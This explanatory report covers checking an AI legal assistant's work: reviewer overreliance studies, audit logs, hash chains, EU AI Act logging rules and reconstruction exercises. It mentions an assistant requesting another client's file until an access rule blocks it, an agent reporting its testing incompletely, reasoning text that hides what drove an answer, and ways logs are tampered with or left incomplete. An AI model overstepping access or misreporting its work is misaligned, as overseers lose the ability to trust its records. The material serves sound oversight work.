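Sending a case to a person helps only if that person notices what is wrong. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* with 46 physicians in dermatology, who made 736 decisions. The physicians first answered each question alone. They then saw an AI assistant's answer with its sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could change their own answer.

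The physicians' average accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right ones to wrong. No group reconsidered its answers without AI, so a second look may account for some of the gain.

When the assistant was wrong and the physician had started out right, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if he or she thought no source supported the assistant's answer, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and the physicians may have found sources more convincing on questions where they were already unsure. But the difference is large, and lawyers could easily make the same mistake. For example, an assistant might report that a duty of secrecy lasts two years and quote a real clause that says the contract lasts two years, when a later clause extends the duty to five. A program that checks quotations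 would not catch this error, because the quoted clause is real.

Other experiments have found less benefit. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. In 560 assessments with AI advice, they switched to the AI's side of the 25% threshold 67 times, and 38 of those switches were from right to wrong. Time pressure didn't make such switches more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several randomised trials. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning. In a 2026 trial, AI improved diagnosis whether physicians consulted it before or after forming their own opinion, but physicians with AI didn't clearly outperform the AI alone. In another experiment, biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations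 didn't solve the problem.

A reviewer can also miss a problem because the AI system never mentioned it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes these errors of omission from errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. A lawyer who sees only the assistant's note is unlikely to spot a clause that the note omits. The firm should therefore give the lawyer the whole agreement and the reason for the escalation, such as two clauses that appear to conflict.

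The same paper reports that people rely less on wrong advice if they have to decide before they see it. The firm could ask the lawyer to answer the riskiest question before seeing the assistant's answer. Explanations can increase overreliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is much easier than working it out. A link to each relevant clause is therefore likely to be more useful than a paragraph of reasoning.

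Sending lawyers too many cases can reduce the total number of errors they catch. Suppose the firm doubles the number of checks from 200 to 400 without giving the lawyer more time, and the share of errors the lawyer catches falls from 80% to 60%. The lawyer then catches about 53 of the 88 errors in the larger group, down from 56 of the 70 in the smaller one. The firm should count the lawyer's available hours before it sets the threshold. After an update, it may also be able to send some risky cases back to the older model instead of to a person, which a later section covers.

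The firm also needs a lawyer to check some of the agreements that the assistant handled confidently, because otherwise the firm won't know how many errors it is missing. With 30 errors among 800 unchecked agreements, a random sample of 80 would contain about three of them.

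## Keeping records of what the system did

A lawyer who checks the assistant's work will sometimes miss an error, and it may be years before anyone notices. In the 2031 lawsuit described earlier, the client asks why the firm's note said the duty of secrecy would last two years. Suppose the agreement says five years, and the assistant read it in October 2026. The firm can explain the mistake only from what it stored in 2026, so it has to decide what to record before the assistant handles its first case.

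### Starting from the questions

The firm can list the questions a client, court or regulator might ask, then work out what evidence would answer each one.

| Question | Evidence the firm needs |
|---|---|
| What did the assistant read? | The agreement as it arrived, the text extracted from it, and the passages retrieved from the playbook |
| Which version of the system read it? | The versions of the model, prompt, tools, playbook and memory, and the settings |
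| What did the assistant do? | Every tool call with its arguments and result, including failed, repeated and blocked steps |
| What did it answer, and what did the lawyer change? | The assistant's draft and the final note |
| Who approved the note? | The lawyer's name, the time, and the exact text the lawyer approved |
| Has anyone altered the record since? | Fingerprints of the entries, with a copy outside the firm's control |

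The firm should then test the list on a particular error. Several things could have turned five years into two. The scanning program may have misread the page, the search may have missed the right clause, the playbook may have been wrong, the model may have misread a clause it was given, or the lawyer may have changed a correct answer. The final note would look the same in every case, so the firm needs enough fields to tell these causes apart. For example, it can detect a scanning error only if it keeps both the scan and the extracted text.

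The firm also has to decide which part of the system writes each field. The software that runs the tools should record the tool calls, because the model's account of what it did is itself generated text. The approval entry should come from the lawyer's login.

Some of this information is the same for hundreds of agreements. The firm can keep a register that lists the model, prompt, playbook and settings of each approved version of the system, along with who approved it and why. Each case record can then give the version number instead of repeating these details.

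The Singapore Consensus divides record-keeping between the companies involved. An agent's developer builds logging that captures inputs, tool calls, outputs and outcomes, and gives users a way to inspect what the agent did for them. The organisation using the agent protects the logs from tampering and sets up alerts. If several agents work together, whoever runs the software that coordinates them has to keep their records connected. A firm that buys its assistant should therefore check before signing whether the supplier will provide the results of tool calls or only the finished note.

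### A sample record

This is what the record of the 2026 agreement might look like, with the fingerprints shortened:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case and run | Agreement 0417, run 1, 14 October 2026, 10:02 |
| Input document | Scan, 16 pages, fingerprint 9f3a… |
| Extracted text | Scanning program 3.2, fingerprint 51c8… |
| System version | 47 (model, prompt 12, playbook 31) |
| Settings | Temperature 0, one answer per question |
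| Retrieved passage | Playbook, section 6: acceptable periods of secrecy |
| Tool call 1 | Search agreement for "term". Result: clause 4, "two years" |
| Tool call 2 | Search agreement for "survival". Result: timed out |
| Tool call 3 | Same search again. Result: timed out |
| Blocked step | Request to open another client's agreement. Access rule 8 refused it |
| Output | "The duty of secrecy lasts two years (clause 4)." |
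| Reviewer's changes | Corrected the notice address, left the duration unchanged |
| Approval | A. Shah, 14 October 2026, 11:40, note version 2 |
| Previous fingerprint | c07d… |
| This record's fingerprint | 2be6… |

A fingerprint, or hash, is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter in the file changes the fingerprint, so a reviewer can confirm that the stored scan is the one the assistant received.

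In 2031 the reviewer can see what went wrong. The search that would have found clause 11, which extends the duty to five years after the agreement ends, failed twice. The assistant answered from clause 4 alone, and the lawyer didn't correct the answer. If the firm had recorded only successful steps, the reviewer would have found one search and a plausible answer. The blocked step didn't contribute to the error, but it would matter to the other client.

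Experts disagree about whether to store the reasoning text that some models write before they answer. The Singapore Consensus recommends that developers record it, including the plans an agent rejected. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) leaves it out of its design and records only the action the model proposed. The paper argues that reasoning text varies between models and versions, that it may contain private information or trade secrets, and that the supplier's contract may forbid customers to log it. A firm that is allowed to keep the reasoning text could use it as a clue to where an error arose, but should rely on the tool results to establish what happened.

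### Why a rerun may not reproduce the decision

A reviewer may not be able to settle the matter by running the agreement through the assistant again, because identical requests can get different answers, as explained earlier, and the supplier may have changed or withdrawn the model by 2031. The firm should therefore record the exact version that the service reports with each answer, not just the product's name.

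A rerun can also mislead the reviewer. If it gives the right answer, the reviewer might wrongly conclude that somebody tampered with the record of the first run. If it gives the same wrong answer, the cause may be different. For example, the search may succeed this time, but the model may misread the clause.

To review the original run without repeating it, the reviewer needs the full text the model received at each step, including the results of tool calls. This text shows that the model never received clause 11. If the firm also kept the ordinary programs, such as the one that calculates end dates, the reviewer can rerun them and get exactly the same results.

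If the model is still available, the reviewer can send it the stored text 20 times, using the stored tool results instead of calling the tools again, which avoids repeating actions such as sending an email. Suppose the model answers "two years" in 18 of the 20 runs, then "five years" in all 20 runs after the reviewer adds clause 11 to the text. The failed search is then the likely cause of the error, even though nobody can reproduce the original run exactly.

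### How a hash chain exposes a change

The record is much less convincing if somebody at the firm could have edited it after the client complained. A hash chain makes many such edits visible. The program calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry and the previous entry's fingerprint. For the first entry, it uses a fixed starting value in place of the previous fingerprint.

In a toy version of the arithmetic, a number represents each entry. An entry's fingerprint comes from multiplying the previous fingerprint by 7, adding the entry's number and keeping the last two digits. The starting value is 0.

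| Entry | Number | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if "2" becomes "5" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages in the agreement | 16 | 7 × 0 + 16 = **16** | **16** |
| Years of secrecy reported | 2 | 7 × 16 + 2 = 114, so **14** | 7 × 16 + 5 = 117, so **17** |
| Staff number of the approving lawyer | 31 | 7 × 14 + 31 = 129, so **29** | 7 × 17 + 31 = 150, so **50** |

Suppose somebody changes the second entry from 2 to 5 to hide the assistant's error, but doesn't change the fingerprints. A checking program calculates a fingerprint of 17 for that entry, finds 14 in the log and reports a mismatch. If the forger replaces the 14 with 17, the second entry passes, but the program now calculates 50 for the third entry and finds 29. The forger therefore has to replace every later fingerprint too.

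The toy version is too weak for real use, because changing the 2 to 102 would also give 14. Real logs often use SHA-256, which has about 10⁷⁷ possible fingerprints. Nobody has published a practical way to find two files with the same fingerprint.

### Why the chain needs an outsider

Anyone who controls the whole log can replace the 14 with 17 and the 29 with 50. A checking program will find nothing wrong, because the altered log is consistent. A computer can rebuild a chain of a million entries in seconds. The firm has the most to gain from changing its own record, so a client has little reason to trust a chain that only the firm holds.

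The firm can solve this by sending fingerprints to someone outside the firm. If it had sent the number 29 in October 2026, a rebuilt log ending in 50 wouldn't match. The latest fingerprint depends on every earlier entry, so the firm only needs to send one each evening. It could send it to the client, its insurer or a timestamping service, which signs the fingerprint together with the date. The recipient doesn't need to see the agreement.

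A digital signature can be good evidence of who approved an entry. The signer uses a secret key to calculate a signature for the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check it. If only the approving lawyer has the secret key, an administrator who alters the approval can't produce a valid signature for the new version. But if the firm's server holds the key, the firm can sign a rebuilt log. A signature also doesn't prove when an entry was made, because the lawyer could sign a false entry in 2031 and date it 2026. A lodged fingerprint is good evidence that the entry existed by a certain date.

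An entry can still be false when it is first written, and a forger can change anything written since the firm last lodged a fingerprint. If the firm lodges one every evening, someone who makes a mistake at ten in the morning has until that evening to rewrite the record of it.

### A log of versions and approvals

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes a log that covers a system's whole life, from choosing a model to handling incidents. Its example is a fictional bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. To investigate, the bank has to know which version of the model was in use, what its prompts and settings were, and who approved them. In many organisations, this information is scattered across technical logs, configuration files and emails.

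In their design, small programs attached to the bank's existing tools report events such as a finished test, a new release or a changed setting. Another program adds each event to a hash chain. An auditor can then filter the log by model or release to reconstruct what was running on a given day. Every entry has the same basic fields:

- an identifier, the time and the type of event
- the system, and the person or program responsible
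- the model, dataset and release concerned
- further details
- the previous fingerprint, the entry's own fingerprint and an optional signature

The log also includes people's decisions, which ordinary technical logs often omit. Staff record approvals, temporary exemptions from the usual controls, and formal statements, such as confirmation that an evaluation is complete. For each decision, they record a name, a reason and any limits, such as which customers it covers. The organisation can then require a logged approval before every release.

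Ojewale and colleagues built a small open-source program to show that the design is practical. It connects to common tools for training and running models with a few lines of code. For live requests, it stores the response time, fingerprints of the question and answer, and a short preview that the user can black out.

This shows that such a log is possible, but not how well it works. The researchers didn't measure the program's speed, try to tamper with its log or test it with real auditors. The program relies on a hash chain alone, so an operator could rebuild the log, although the wider design allows for signatures and outside timestamps. The program also leaves encryption and access controls to the user. The researchers acknowledge that a log establishes the order of events but not whether one caused another. If complaints rise the week after a bank changes its prompt, somebody still has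 to investigate whether the change caused the rise.

### A flight recorder for single actions

Bindschaedler and colleagues' Agent Flight Recorder works at a finer level and records each action an agent takes. An entry has eight parts:

- the action the model proposed
- the rules that software checked it against, and the results
- any human approval
- the command that actually ran
- its effects
- the sources the agent had read
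- the versions of the software
- any other agent that requested the action

The separate fields for proposed and actual commands are useful when a guardrail, a program that stops forbidden actions, blocks a command. At the law firm, for example, the log would show that the assistant requested another client's agreement but never opened it.

The recorder groups entries into batches of, for example, 100. It combines their fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and continues until one fingerprint is left for the whole batch. This structure is a Merkle tree. The firm can prove that an entry belongs to a batch of 100 by revealing only that entry and seven fingerprints, without showing the reviewer the other 99 entries. The recorder links each batch to the previous one and publishes the resulting fingerprint on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain.

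The researchers created a log of 10,000 artificial entries and tampered with it in four ways, at ten positions each.

| Tampering | Detected by hash chain alone | With batches | With published fingerprints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleting an entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Creating a second, consistent version of the log | 0% | 0% | 100% |

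The hash chain missed edits and deletions only at the last entry, because no later fingerprint depended on it. The bottom row, which covers an operator who rewrites the log, matters most if the client distrusts the firm. Batches made no difference in that row. These percentages follow from how the methods work and don't estimate how often real forgers would get caught.

The system recorded entries quickly, taking a median of about 48 microseconds each. Each entry took up 512 bytes, compared with 272 in a plain log. Publishing fingerprints for 100,000 entries in batches of 100 would cost about $6,885 on the main Ethereum blockchain but $2.30 on a network built on top of it. At the lower price, a law firm could publish one fingerprint every working day for less than a dollar a year.

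Most firms don't need a blockchain, though. According to the researchers' comparison, a hash chain on storage that can't be overwritten is enough for internal audits. If the parties can agree on an auditor in advance, a timestamping service may be simpler and cheaper. The firm and its client could name one in their contract. A blockchain is most useful to parties who haven't agreed on whom to trust. The researchers compared these options only on paper and didn't test the alternatives to a blockchain.

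The researchers also planted failures in artificial logs and searched for them. A text search for guardrail checks returned 79 entries, only one of which was relevant. A search of the recorder's labelled fields returned only that entry. For a question about delegation, the text search returned 13 entries, one of them relevant. The researchers knew which failures they had planted and wrote the searches themselves, so an investigator who doesn't know what to look for may benefit less. Their only real data came from five runs of a coding agent, totalling 38 actions.

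The recorder also can't log an action that bypasses it. If an engineer connects the assistant directly to the email system, the chain will look complete even though the emails are missing. The firm can look for such gaps by comparing the log with other systems' records. For example, it could compare the number of model requests in the log with the number on the supplier's bill.

If an intruder takes over the computer that writes the log, nobody can trust the entries written afterwards. An operator can delay publishing a fingerprint to gain time to rewrite entries, so someone outside should check that each fingerprint arrives. A fingerprint also can't restore the agreement if the firm loses it.

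### What the EU's AI Act requires

*Article 12* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. *EU AI Act* (2025), an article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, explains that these logs help to identify new risks or substantial changes to the system, let its provider track its performance after release, and let the organisations that use it monitor its operation.

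The Act leaves most of what logs must contain open and sets minimum fields only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. Those systems' logs must record when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, which inputs produced a match, and who verified the results. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that Article 12 also doesn't require hash chains or signatures.

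Two other articles set how long the logs must be kept. Under Article 19, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers (the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name) must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose. That period must be at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Article 26 sets the same six-month minimum for deployers, the organisations that use the system.

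These duties don't bind the law firm, because its assistant isn't high-risk. Even for high-risk uses, they start in December 2027 at the earliest. Six months of logs would be far too little for the firm, because a client in England and Wales usually has six years to sue for breach of contract. A firm that deleted its logs after six months would have none to produce if a client sued in 2031.

People also disagree about whether technical logs are enough to comply with the EU AI Act. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and errors don't satisfy Article 12 when people and AI share high-risk work. Many serious failures come from confusion over who was responsible for what, or from poor supervision, and these logs don't capture either. This is an interpretation of the law, not a ruling, but it applies well to the sample record, which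 shows that the lawyer approved the note but not whether the lawyer opened the agreement first.

### The unfinished logging standard

Providers should eventually get more detailed instructions from ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for logging in AI systems. According to VDE's summary of a 2025 draft, a system should log events during normal operation, during automatic monitoring, and whenever a person intervenes. For errors, the log should cover the failed operation, any retries, the fallback, and whether the system passed the problem to a person. The two failed searches in the sample record would count as failed operations. The draft doesn't require a fixed format, but an annex contains a sample data structure.

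The standard is still unfinished. Voting on the draft, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), closed in February 2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the standard had reached the final-draft stage, and StandICT.eu's undated catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence*, also lists it as a final draft.

A European standard, prEN 18229-1, will refer to it, but was at an earlier stage in June. Once the EU formally recognises such a standard, companies that follow it are presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European Commission announced the first such recognition under the Act in October, but Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the standard covers quality management. For now, a buyer can ask a supplier how its logs compare with the draft, but should be wary of any claim that they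 meet a finished EU logging standard.

### Records in financial services

Financial firms have kept records of their business and communications since long before AI. In *AI compliance* (Diana, Craparo and colleagues, 2026), three lawyers and a specialist from the archiving company Smarsh explain that American regulators apply existing recordkeeping rules to AI, so a firm must keep any AI output that counts as a record under those rules.

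It is difficult to decide what counts as a record. FINRA, which oversees American brokers, treats a chatbot's exchanges with the public as communications. An output that proves the firm carried out a compliance check may also be a record. A draft that an employee edits and saves elsewhere may not be, and Craparo admits that it often depends on the use. The guidance is less clear for internal chatbots and agents. Some firms keep those exchanges in their ordinary office software for longer than usual, without moving them to an archive that prevents changes. They then at least have the material if a regulator asks for it.

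The law firm shouldn't rely only on the legal minimum when deciding which records to keep. Even if no rule requires the firm to keep the assistant's first draft, it needs that draft to show what the lawyer changed. In the 2031 case, the draft proves that the assistant introduced the error and the lawyer missed it.

### Confidentiality, privilege and cost

A complete record contains the information that the firm has promised to protect, including the agreement, the names of the people in it, and the lawyer's corrections, which may reveal legal advice. Legal privilege generally lets a client keep such advice from an opponent in court, but careless sharing with outsiders can jeopardize that protection. Data protection law also limits how long the firm may keep personal information. A more thorough log exposes more information to anyone who breaks into it or obtains it through a court order.

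Storage is a smaller problem. If each of the firm's 2,000 agreements a year produces 20 entries of 512 bytes, the entries total about 20 megabytes. A 5-megabyte scan of each agreement adds 10 gigabytes, which is still cheap to store. Ojewale and colleagues point out that busy systems can generate millions of entries, and organisations then need tools to summarise and search them.

The simplest protection is to remove sensitive details, for example by replacing names and prices with labels before engineers see a log. But the firm can't know in advance which details will matter in a dispute, so it should keep an unredacted copy. Replacing text with a fingerprint doesn't always hide it. If an entry contained only the fingerprint of "two years", anyone could calculate the fingerprints of "one year", "two years" and so on until one matched. Adding a long random number to the text before calculating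 the fingerprint prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

A better option for full records is to keep the sensitive content separately from the chain. The law firm could use three stores:

| Store | Contents | Who can read it | How long the firm keeps it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Fingerprints, times, version numbers | Auditors and administrators | As long as any case record it protects |
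| Case records | Agreements, tool results, drafts, approvals | Lawyers on the case, and reviewers with permission | Until the time for claims has passed |
| Technical logs | Redacted errors and response times | Engineers | A few months |

This arrangement also lets the firm delete the agreement and still verify all the other entries, because the chain contains only the agreement's fingerprint. Removing an agreement stored in the chain itself would break the chain. The firm should delete every copy, including those at the supplier and in backups. The chain may still contain personal information, such as when a particular lawyer approved a note, so it needs an end date too.

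Encryption, which makes text unreadable without a key, allows more precise access. In the Agent Flight Recorder, every entry has its own key, so an auditor investigating three entries out of a thousand can receive just those three keys. But the system derives the keys for a whole batch from one batch key. If a court orders the firm to hand over the batch key, the recipient can read everything in the batch. The batch key also complicates deletion, because the firm can use it to recreate an entry's key after destroying it. If a batch mixes several clients' agreements, the firm can't destroy the batch key without losing the other clients' records. A law firm could avoid this by giving each client's case an independent key. Even then, Bindschaedler and colleagues caution that whether destroying a key counts as deletion under EU data protection law depends on the circumstances.

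The firm should also log access to the records. Ojewale and colleagues suggest logging who exports which entries and when, and warn that audit logs shouldn't become an excuse to monitor staff. A client may ask whether a lawyer opened the agreement before approving the note, so the firm has a good reason to record that. It has much less reason to record every mouse movement, and lawyers who expect their managers to study such data may start clicking through pages just to look thorough.

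## Testing whether the records answer a reviewer's questions

Before a client sues, the firm can test its records with a reconstruction exercise. A reviewer who had nothing to do with a case gets only its records and has to work out what happened, whether the work complied with the firm's rules, and who was responsible. The firm then compares the reviewer's answers with the facts.

### Running the exercise

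The firm needs cases whose facts it knows from sources other than the records under test, or it would be comparing the records with themselves. For real past cases, it can use the email server, the supplier's bill and the recollections of the lawyers involved. It should also stage some cases, in which a member of staff runs an invented agreement through the assistant, watches every step, and writes down the facts before anyone opens the log.

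Suppose the firm picks ten past cases and stages ten more. The past cases should include some escalated agreements and some from just before and after a change to the playbook. The reviewer could be a lawyer from another department or an outside auditor, and may not phone the engineer who set up the assistant, since that engineer may have left by 2031. For each case, the reviewer answers five questions and cites the entry behind each answer:

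- What did the assistant read, and what steps did it take?
- If the note is wrong, where did the error start?
- Did the case comply with each of the firm's rules?
- Who approved the note?
- Is anything missing from the record, and has anyone changed it?

The reviewer must be allowed to answer "impossible to tell", and the firm should mark that answer correct when the record lacks the evidence. Otherwise the reviewer may guess, and a lucky guess would hide the gap that the exercise is meant to find.

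### What to plant and what to score

The firm should plant failures in copies of the records. It should then recalculate the fingerprints, because otherwise the reviewer could find most of the changes by running the program that checks the hash chain. It should leave some copies unchanged so that the reviewer can't assume every record has a fault.

| Planted failure | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| A staged note goes out without approval, and the log is complete | The firm broke its approval rule |
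| Approver's name deleted | Impossible to tell whether a named lawyer approved the note |
| Two failed searches deleted | The record is incomplete, because the search tool's own log shows three searches |
| Playbook 31 changed to playbook 30 | Someone altered the record, because the register lists playbook 31 for that version of the system |
| Invented approval added | The approval is unsupported, because the lawyer didn't log in that day |
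| None | The record is intact |

Zhao and colleagues (2026) propose a similar test in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* but haven't run it. They would count correct verdicts, correct answers of "undecidable" and false findings of a violation, and time each check. The firm should also count how often the reviewer says an unaltered record was altered. It should keep these scores separate because wrongly accusing a lawyer and overlooking a missing approval cause different kinds of harm.

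Twenty cases are too few to prove that the records are reliable. Even if the reviewer answers all 20 correctly, the firm can only rule out a failure rate above about 14%, with 95% confidence. But a single case can reveal that the log never records a field the reviewer needs.

### How readers did in a real exercise

In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran an exercise of this kind on coding agents. A harness is a program that passes messages between a model and its tools, and usually also writes the log. The researchers ran five harnesses on 14 programming tasks, then asked three AI models and a panel of people to reconstruct the runs from the logs. These readers also saw the failing test from before each run and the final code changes.

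With the logs, the AI readers correctly named the fault in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with at most 17% when they had only the finished code. The human panel named it in 11 of 14 tasks.

Readers were much worse at noticing tampering. The researchers took 115 logs and removed, changed or added one item in a copy of each.

| Reader | Altered logs called altered | Unaltered logs called altered |
|---|---|---|
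| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

The researchers had made the changes hard to spot, so readers would probably catch a larger share of careless ones. But logs can also mislead when nobody has tampered with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. When the model made several at once, the harness rejected them and recorded neither the calls nor the rejection. This and a similar fault left gaps in 19 of 28 logs in one set of runs, and nothing in those logs indicated that anything was missing.

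The researchers found the gaps because they had kept a second log outside the harness. A program that compared the two logs in both directions reported 64 of 66 planted alterations in one set of runs and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs. Giving the AI readers the second log didn't help them name the fault more often. A law firm should therefore have a program compare the assistant's log with those of the email server and the search tool, and have the reviewer investigate the mismatches. The percentages may not carry over to legal work, since these were programming runs of at most seven minutes.

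### Five dimensions of auditability

When a reviewer fails an exercise, the firm needs to know what was wrong with the record. *Auditable Agents*, the April 2026 paper introduced earlier, gives two metrics for each of its five dimensions of auditability.

| Dimension | Reviewer's question | Metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | Share of relevant actions that appear in the log; average share of the necessary fields kept for each of those actions |
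| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | Share of phases, such as retries and approvals, that the log shows; total length of the missing phases |
| Policy checkability | Did it comply? | Share of rules that the record can settle; delay between a violation and the moment the record reveals it |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Share of actions with a complete chain from the program that acted back to the person who started the task; average length of the recovered chains |
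| Evidence integrity | Can the reviewer trust the record? | Protection on a scale from 0 to 3 (none, append-only, hash chain, signed); time needed to verify it |

The sample record of agreement 0417 can illustrate the first four metrics. Suppose the case involved eight relevant actions: consulting the playbook, three searches, the blocked request, the lawyer's correction, the approval and sending the note. A log that omitted the two failed searches would cover six of the eight, so it would score 75% on the first metric. If a reviewer needs five fields to reconstruct each action and the log keeps four, the second metric is 80%. A log that listed every action by name, with no details, would score 100% on the first metric and close to zero on the second.

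The last search was a retry, which the paper treats as a separate phase. If the case had six phases and the log shows all but the retry, lifecycle coverage is five out of six, or 83%, and the gap is one step long. The researchers acknowledge that this metric may not distinguish a phase that never happened from one that nobody recorded, unless the log marks where each phase starts and ends.

The paper defines a system as auditable if it meets the organisation's thresholds on seven of the ten metrics. The other three (the delay in revealing a violation, the average chain length and the verification time) measure the quality of the audit but don't determine whether one is possible. The paper gives no guidance on setting the thresholds, so the firm has to choose them according to the harm a gap in the records could do.

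### How one missing field can make a rule uncheckable

The paper also contains a formal result about rules that a program can check. Each rule requires certain fields. If one of these fields is missing from every entry relevant to the rule, nobody can tell from the record whether the rule was followed, no matter how much else the record contains.

A law firm may require a named lawyer to approve every letter before it is sent. To check compliance, a reviewer needs to know which version was sent and when, which version was approved and when, and who approved it. If the log records everything except the approver, the approval could have come from a lawyer, a trainee or an engineer's test account. Even if the firm stores 20 entries for each of the 2,000 letters it sends a year, it can't confirm that any of them complied.

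Without the approver's name, a reviewer can't check other rules either. The firm may require a partner to approve notes on foreign-law agreements, and may forbid lawyers to approve notes they drafted themselves. If the firm has ten rules and three of them, including the earlier one, depend on the approver's name, a reviewer can check only 70% of the rules from the record. Adding a field for the name fixes the problem for future letters, but for old ones the firm has to hope that another system, such as the login server, kept it.

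Nian and colleagues admit that the result isn't deep, since it follows almost directly from their definition of a checkable rule. The result can also understate what a reviewer can determine about an individual letter. If a complete log contains no approval of any kind for a letter, the reviewer can tell that the letter broke the rule without knowing the missing name.

That exception depends on the log being complete, which is a main concern of Zhao and colleagues. They use the example of an invented firm that claims "a person approves every external email". For one email, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked to confirm it, but the server that should hold a formal approval for that recipient and attachment has none. If the server's log is complete, this email disproves the claim under the firm's policy. For another email, the firm has lost the server's log for that hour. A reviewer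 would be wrong to call this a violation, because the approval may have existed.

Confirming the claim takes much more evidence than disproving it. The reviewer needs an approval for every email and evidence that no email is missing from the log. A hash chain can't provide that evidence. In one of the paper's examples, the agent's signed log passes every check but lists three emails, while the mail server shows four.

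Before the exercise, the law firm should turn each promise into a claim a reviewer can test. "A lawyer approves everything" could become "a lawyer on the firm's list approved the exact text of every note sent through the email server in October 2026 before it was sent". The firm should also state which records will be used to test each claim and who writes those records.

### Evidence for the framework

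Nian and colleagues support their framework with evidence from three tools that they helped to develop. The first, Agent Audit, scans code for security flaws without running it. When they applied it to six open-source agent projects, it reported 617 findings, 269 of them critical. In 64% of the findings, an agent's tool accepted input from the model without checking it. The researchers argue that projects with such basic flaws are unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

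The scan is indirect evidence because it didn't measure whether anyone could audit the projects. Some of the findings may also be false alarms, since only 134 were in the tool's highest confidence tier. When the researchers scanned a different platform with a later version, automatic sorting marked 615 of 680 findings as likely false positives, mostly because the platform deliberately gives its extensions wide powers. The scans didn't include commercial products.

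The second tool, Aegis, checks each tool call against the organisation's rules before the call runs, then allows it, blocks it or holds it for a person to approve. It also writes a signed entry in a hash chain. Over 1,000 calls, this added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and 99% of calls were delayed by no more than 23.1 milliseconds. For an assistant that makes 20 calls per agreement, the total would be roughly a sixth of a second, while a single model response typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds. The delay is therefore a weak reason for not keeping records, although the measurement excludes the time a person needs to approve a held call.

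Aegis also blocked all 48 attacks in a test and wrongly flagged 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The researchers selected the attacks themselves, so the perfect score is weak evidence that Aegis would stop attackers who try to get around it. The log identifies the program that made each call more reliably than it identifies the person or agent that originally asked for it.

The third tool is meant to recover information after the logs are gone. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, gave each agent in a team a secret key that slightly shifts the probabilities of the words it writes. This leaves a statistical pattern that an auditor with the keys can use to work out which agent wrote which passage. In teams of four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of the text correctly. Two language models judging from the text alone attributed less than a third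 correctly.

Finding the agent that caused a failure was harder. After the researchers removed the agents' names from transcripts of failed tasks, the method helped identify the responsible agent in 22% to 24% of cases, compared with 0% to 4% without it. With the names in place, the figure was 33% to 54%. The method works only if somebody builds it into the agents beforehand and the agents cooperate, and heavy rewriting weakens the pattern. The law firm also couldn't use it to find out who approved a letter, because that information was never in the text.

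None of this work includes a complete audit of a single system. The firm's own exercise would provide one for its assistant. Before buying, the firm can ask the supplier to complete the paper's Auditability Card, which has one question for each dimension and a sixth about what happens when logs are missing. The researchers answered the sixth question for Aegis by saying that it has no built-in recovery.

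### Finding the evidence in a long log

A record can contain all the evidence and still be too long for a reviewer to get through. At 30 seconds per entry, a reviewer would need ten minutes for the 20 entries on one agreement, but nearly 17 hours for the 2,000 entries an agent could leave after working through a whole data room.

*LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a program that lets the reviewer start from a conclusion and work backwards. The program copies the messages, commands and results of an agent's session without changing the agent. A language model then groups these entries into units, such as a command with its output, and groups the units into phases, such as inspecting the data or checking a result. It also adds labelled links between them, which can show, for example, that a command used a file, a test checked a change, or a table supports a conclusion. The reviewer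 follows the links from the conclusion to the documents and actions behind it, and can open the original entries at any point.

For agreement 0417, a link from "two years" might lead to clause 4 and the search that found it. The reviewer would find no link to a successful search for a surviving duty of secrecy and could ask why.

The researchers give two examples, both with GPT-5.5 as a coding agent. In the first, the agent summarised air-quality measurements. Its program crashed because an optional component was missing, and the agent repaired and reran it. The links connected the final report to its tables and chart, and from there to the crash, the repair and the later checks. In the second, the agent added a function to a programming library. The first version passed its test, but the agent then noticed a problem with missing inputs, fixed it and added another test. In its final message,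 the agent mentioned only one successful test run, while the links showed which test had checked which behaviour.

The examples show that a reviewer can trace a conclusion this way, but the researchers didn't test whether the links help reviewers work faster or catch more errors. They also didn't check whether the program produces the same links when it processes a session twice. A model chooses the links, so it may miss one or invent one, and the researchers call the result an aid rather than a source of truth. A firm could test such a tool in its own exercise by giving half the reviewers the links and the other half the plain log, then comparing their scores and times.

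### Why written reasoning is not proof

Some records also include the model's reasoning text, but this text may leave out something that influenced the answer, so reviewers can't assume it shows what caused the answer. For example, if a lawyer's request ends with "I think it's two years", the assistant might adopt that guess and then write a paragraph about clause 4 that never mentions the lawyer's remark.

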